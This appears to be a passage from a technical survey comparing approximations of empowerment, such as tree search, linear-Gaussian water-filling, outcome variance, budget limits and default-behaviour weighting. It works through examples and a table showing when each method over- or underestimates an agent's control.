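Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, first used random sampling, which could miss whole regions of the Minecraft-like world. In a deterministic world, the number of different final states in the sample never overestimates the number the agent can reach. The randomness sometimes helped, since it led agents to adapt to the same environment in different ways.

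The tree search that Salge and colleagues introduced in 2018 replaced this method. Each node of the tree represents an opening, and its children add one more action. The program keeps starting from the current state and working its way down. If a node has actions that it hasn't tried, the program picks one of them at random. Otherwise, it follows the child with the highest score,

$$\frac{\text{different final states found}}{\text{visits}} + 0.01\sqrt{\frac{\log(\text{visits to the starting node})}{\text{visits}}}.$$

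The first term favours openings that keep leading to new states, and the second favours openings the program has rarely visited. When the program reaches the horizon, it adds the final state to the set stored at each node on the path. Once it runs out of time, it chooses the first action whose set is largest.

Salge and colleagues checked the results against exact values in 1,000 small random worlds, with a horizon of four steps. An exhaustive search needed 22,621 calls to the world model, each of which simulates one action. With the fewest calls, all the methods did about as well as choosing at random, finding the best first action roughly a quarter of the time. With more calls, tree search did better than random sampling.

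The improvement came partly from three modifications. The first gives extra credit for final states that no neighbouring branch has found, and the second tries every possible last action instead of one. The third also counts the states the agent passes through on the way, so the result is no longer empowerment at a fixed horizon. This total can be too high, because an agent that couldn't leave a conveyor belt would get credit for every position it passed.

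A second experiment placed the agent on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a narrow bridge to a much larger area. The agent looked ten steps ahead, which allows about 62 billion sequences, and could make at most 10,000 model calls. Salge and colleagues repeated this 100 times and recorded how often the agent headed for the bridge:

| Method | Headed for the bridge |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2% |
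| Plain tree search | under 5% |
| Tree search with all three modifications | 52% |

Crossing the bridge takes a specific series of four actions. A random sequence has a 1 in $12^4 = 20{,}736$ chance of starting with that series, and 10,000 calls allow only about 1,000 complete sequences. The program will therefore usually run out of calls before it crosses. Plain tree search has the same difficulty because it scores openings by the states it has already found, so the bridge gets no extra score until the first crossing. The modifications help by getting more information from each sequence, for example by showing early on that some openings end in the lava.

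### Small changes to doing nothing

A robot that can apply any force has infinitely many action sequences. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) builds on an approximation for single agents that some of the same researchers published in 2024. The approximation considers only small departures from doing nothing.

The program first simulates what would happen if the agent applied no force. It then calculates how much a small push at each moment would change the final state, and records these effects in a matrix $F$. Next, it assumes that the pushes follow a Gaussian distribution with limited total power $P$ and that the agent's sensor adds Gaussian noise. The last step divides the power among the possible patterns of pushes, giving more to patterns whose effects stand out from the noise and none to the weakest. This step is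 called water-filling. In bits, the result is

$$\mathfrak{E} \approx \max_{\Sigma}\; \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\left|CF\Sigma F^{\top}C^{\top} + \Sigma_z\right|}{\left|\Sigma_z\right|}, \qquad \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) \le P.$$

The matrix $C$ selects the parts of the state that the agent's sensor measures. $\Sigma$ describes the spread of the pushes, and $\Sigma_z$ describes the noise. The vertical bars denote determinants, and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total power.

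With a single push that moves the agent by $g$ units per unit of force, the formula becomes $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + g^2P/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Let $P = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. Two simple examples show that the approximation can be wrong in either direction:

- Suppose a push of $u$ moves the agent by $u^3$. The effect of a very small push is practically zero, so $g = 0$ and the formula gives zero bits. But pushes of 1 and −1 take the agent to clearly different places, so the true capacity is at least one bit.
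- Suppose small pushes move the agent by 100 units per unit of force, but there is a wall one unit away on each side. The formula gives 9.97 bits because it leaves out the walls. With them, the capacity can't exceed 3.33 bits.

In a chaotic system, a tiny push can have an enormous effect later. The entries of $F$ then grow rapidly with the horizon, and the formula counts very fine control among the agent's abilities. To use that control, the agent would need an equally precise model of the system.

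For groups of agents, Shah and colleagues treat the other agents' actions as extra noise. The program finds each agent's best distribution of actions in turn, given the others' current distributions, and repeats this until no distribution changes. This method probably underestimates the control of an agent that can predict its neighbours, because the actions it can predict aren't noise to it.

In one experiment, an elastic tendon connected the tips of two pendulums, and each agent maximised its own empowerment over its angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the other back. Agents of similar strength could both get upright. If one agent instead maximised the other's empowerment, the other could sometimes get upright even when it was too weak to do so alone.

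Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to align with their neighbours. When the agents did not maximise empowerment, the flock soon moved in one direction and its members lost most of their control over their own headings. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. An earlier method, which counts the different views an agent could have in future, produces a flock that stays together and aligned, so the result depends on what the agents measure. Neither experiment compares the approximation with exact capacity, so neither tests its accuracy.

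### The spread of sampled outcomes

A method that needs even less computation is to simulate random action sequences and measure how much the final states differ, for example by their variance. Yuqing Du and colleagues used a proxy of this kind in 2020 so that an assistant could estimate a person's control in real time.

Variance and capacity can rank agents differently, because variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are and capacity on how many the agent can reliably tell apart. Suppose one agent can reach two places 100 metres apart, and another can reach 100 places spread evenly along a 10-metre path. If each agent's samples fall equally on all its places, the first has the higher variance (2,500 square metres against about 8) but the lower capacity (1 bit against 6.64).

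Noise causes another problem, because outcomes can vary even when the agent has no control over them. Suppose every action sends the agent to one of 1,000 places at random. A sample of 100 action sequences will end in about 95 different places. An analyst who assumed the world was deterministic would estimate the capacity from this count as 6.6 bits, although it is actually zero.

In one of Anthony's experiments, a player on top of a wall could drop into either of two rooms. In half of the runs, the controls in the eastern room were rotated, so that, for instance, pressing north moved the player south. A program that counted how many places the player could go made much the same choices as it did without the rotation, since the rotation doesn't reduce that number. The program that used soft-horizon empowerment chose the western room in all 1,000 runs, because the player didn't know which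 controls it would get in the east and so its actions there had less predictable effects.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* has since replaced the variance with an estimate that a neural network learns from experience.

### What the agent can afford

The restrictions so far concern memory, search time or the size of the agent's actions. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, instead leaves out sequences that an agent can't pay for. The paper develops a theory of what makes something an agent, based on six basic mechanisms, which are the "birds" of the title. Every action has a cost $c(a)$, and the state includes a budget $r$. A sequence counts only if its total cost fits the budget at the start:

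$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} c(a_t) \le r(s_0).$$

Feasible empowerment is the capacity with only these sequences, and Tsiokos calculates it exactly for small worlds.

The rule can leave out sequences the agent could carry out. Suppose each step uses one unit of the agent's budget and the agent starts with two units. The rule excludes every three-step sequence, even if the agent would find another unit after the first step. The rule can also include sequences the agent could not finish, for example if it loses its budget halfway through a sequence that its starting budget would cover. Tsiokos acknowledges both kinds of error and treats the measure as a proxy.

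In one of his results, for a world where an agent moves around a ring and can repair itself, the median feasible empowerment over two steps was 1.66 bits with the full set of mechanisms and 0.79 bits with the costs turned off. Removing costs can't reduce the capacity of a fixed channel, since every sequence within the budget is still available without them. The two figures come from separate configurations and the paper doesn't explain the difference, so they don't isolate the effect of the budget.

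None of the constraints is computational. Actions use resources, and the calculation includes every sequence the agent has the resources to carry out, however hard it would be to find. Even learning is modeled as a change to the world. A higher skill level makes the agent's moves slip less often, which raises the median from 0.73 to 1.34 bits. This can represent an agent getting better at carrying out its moves, but not one that doesn't know where to go.

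Limiting how much the agent can compute doesn't fix this. At the machine that applies a one-way permutation $f$, let each trial run of $f$ be an action, and allow the agent at most $2^{40}$ trial runs but unlimited typing. This limit excludes long searches, but it still allows every sequence that types a string immediately, without any trial runs. Some allowed sequence therefore still leads to each of the $2^{128}$ final states, and feasible empowerment is still 128 bits.

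Tsiokos guards against a related mistake. In one small world, an outside schedule determines the next state and the agent's actions have no effect. An analyst who treats the schedule as one of the agent's actions calculates one bit of empowerment, while the correct model gives zero.

### Rare options

Instead of leaving states out entirely, an analyst could give less weight to states that the agent seldom visits. A simple version starts from a default behaviour, such as acting at random or following past habits. Let $p_0(s)$ be the probability that this behaviour ends in state $s$. The entropy

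$$H_0 = -\sum_s p_0(s)\log_2 p_0(s)$$

then serves as a weighted count of the states, in bits. It equals $\log_2 k$ if the default reaches $k$ states equally often, and a state that the default hardly ever reaches adds almost nothing. Soft-horizon empowerment uses a similar idea for its second stage, where every continuation has the same weight.

An office has four exits. A worker uses three of them equally often and leaves by the fire exit one day in 10,000. Locking the fire exit would reduce the capacity from 2 bits to 1.58 bits. The count weighted by how often the worker uses each exit would fall by only about 0.001 bits, even though the worker can leave by the unlocked fire exit whenever there is a fire.

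Suppose the fire exit is replaced by a door with a four-digit code that the worker doesn't know. If the worker tries one random code a day, this door also opens once in 10,000 days on average, so it has the same weight. The default probability is the same whether the agent rarely reaches a state because it seldom wants to or because it can't find the way there. Attainment probability distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 for the fire exit and 1 in 10,000 for the door with the code.

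The Sokoban level with three boxes is a more realistic case. Only 13 of its 268 million sequences fully recover a box, so a player moving at random would do it about once in 21 million attempts. Anthony notes that a person looking at the level could work out which positions to aim for.

Weighting by default behaviour can also overestimate what an agent can do. On the permutation machine, random typing gives a weighted count of 128 bits, the same misleading figure that effective empowerment gives.

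Measuring the information an agent needs to depart from a default handles the fire exit better. Choosing the exit takes about 13.3 bits, but an agent that can process that many can still use it.

### The agent's limits and the analyst's limits

Leaving out action sequences can never increase exact capacity. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the sequences that remain from the full set $\mathcal{A}$. Any way of mixing the sequences in $\mathcal{K}$ is also a way of mixing those in $\mathcal{A}$, with probability zero for the rest, so

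$$\max_{p \text{ on } \mathcal{K}} I(A;\, S_n \mid s) \;\le\; \max_{p \text{ on } \mathcal{A}} I(A;\, S_n \mid s).$$

Merging states that the analyst doesn't want to distinguish can't increase the capacity either, as long as the rest of the channel stays the same. The linear approximation replaces the world's response with a different one, so the capacity calculated from it can exceed the true capacity.

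A restricted capacity that is below the full capacity can still be higher or lower than what the agent can attain. On the permutation machine, an agent that can make $2^{40}$ trial runs has reliable control over slightly fewer than 40 bits. The restricted capacity is 20 bits if the analyst keeps $2^{20}$ strings, which is too low, and 100 bits if the analyst keeps $2^{100}$, which is far too high. It depends on the analyst's choice of strings, not on the agent.

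| Method | Compared with exact capacity | Can be too high for the agent if | Can be too low for the agent if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few remembered sequences | Never higher | The analyst's search found a sequence that the agent couldn't | The agent can work out sequences it hasn't stored |
| Random sampling or plain tree search, deterministic world | Never higher | The agent searches less than the analyst | The agent knows about a narrow passage that the search missed |
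| Linear-Gaussian approximation | Higher or lower | Walls or other limits stop large movements | Only large pushes have an effect |
| Spread of sampled outcomes | No fixed relation | Noise scatters the outcomes | Many useful options lie close together |
| Initial budget | Never higher | An affordable sequence is hard to find | The agent can earn more on the way |
| Weighting by default behaviour, deterministic world | Never higher | The agent reaches many states but can't choose among them | An easy option is rarely used |

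A restriction describes the agent's own limits only if the agent itself carries out the search. Suppose a robot in a deterministic world runs the plain tree search on its own computer and stores an action sequence for every final state in its set. If its model is correct, it can then produce any of those states on request. On the permutation machine, it would end up with the table of $2^{40}$ solved targets, or 40 bits. This underestimates capacity, but it is a sound estimate of what the robot has learned to do.

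The same search is much less informative about anyone else's power. If the robot uses it to measure the power of a person standing on the platform in the lava, the search may never find the route across the bridge, even though the person can see the bridge and walk over it. The robot would then calculate that removing the bridge does not reduce the person's power.
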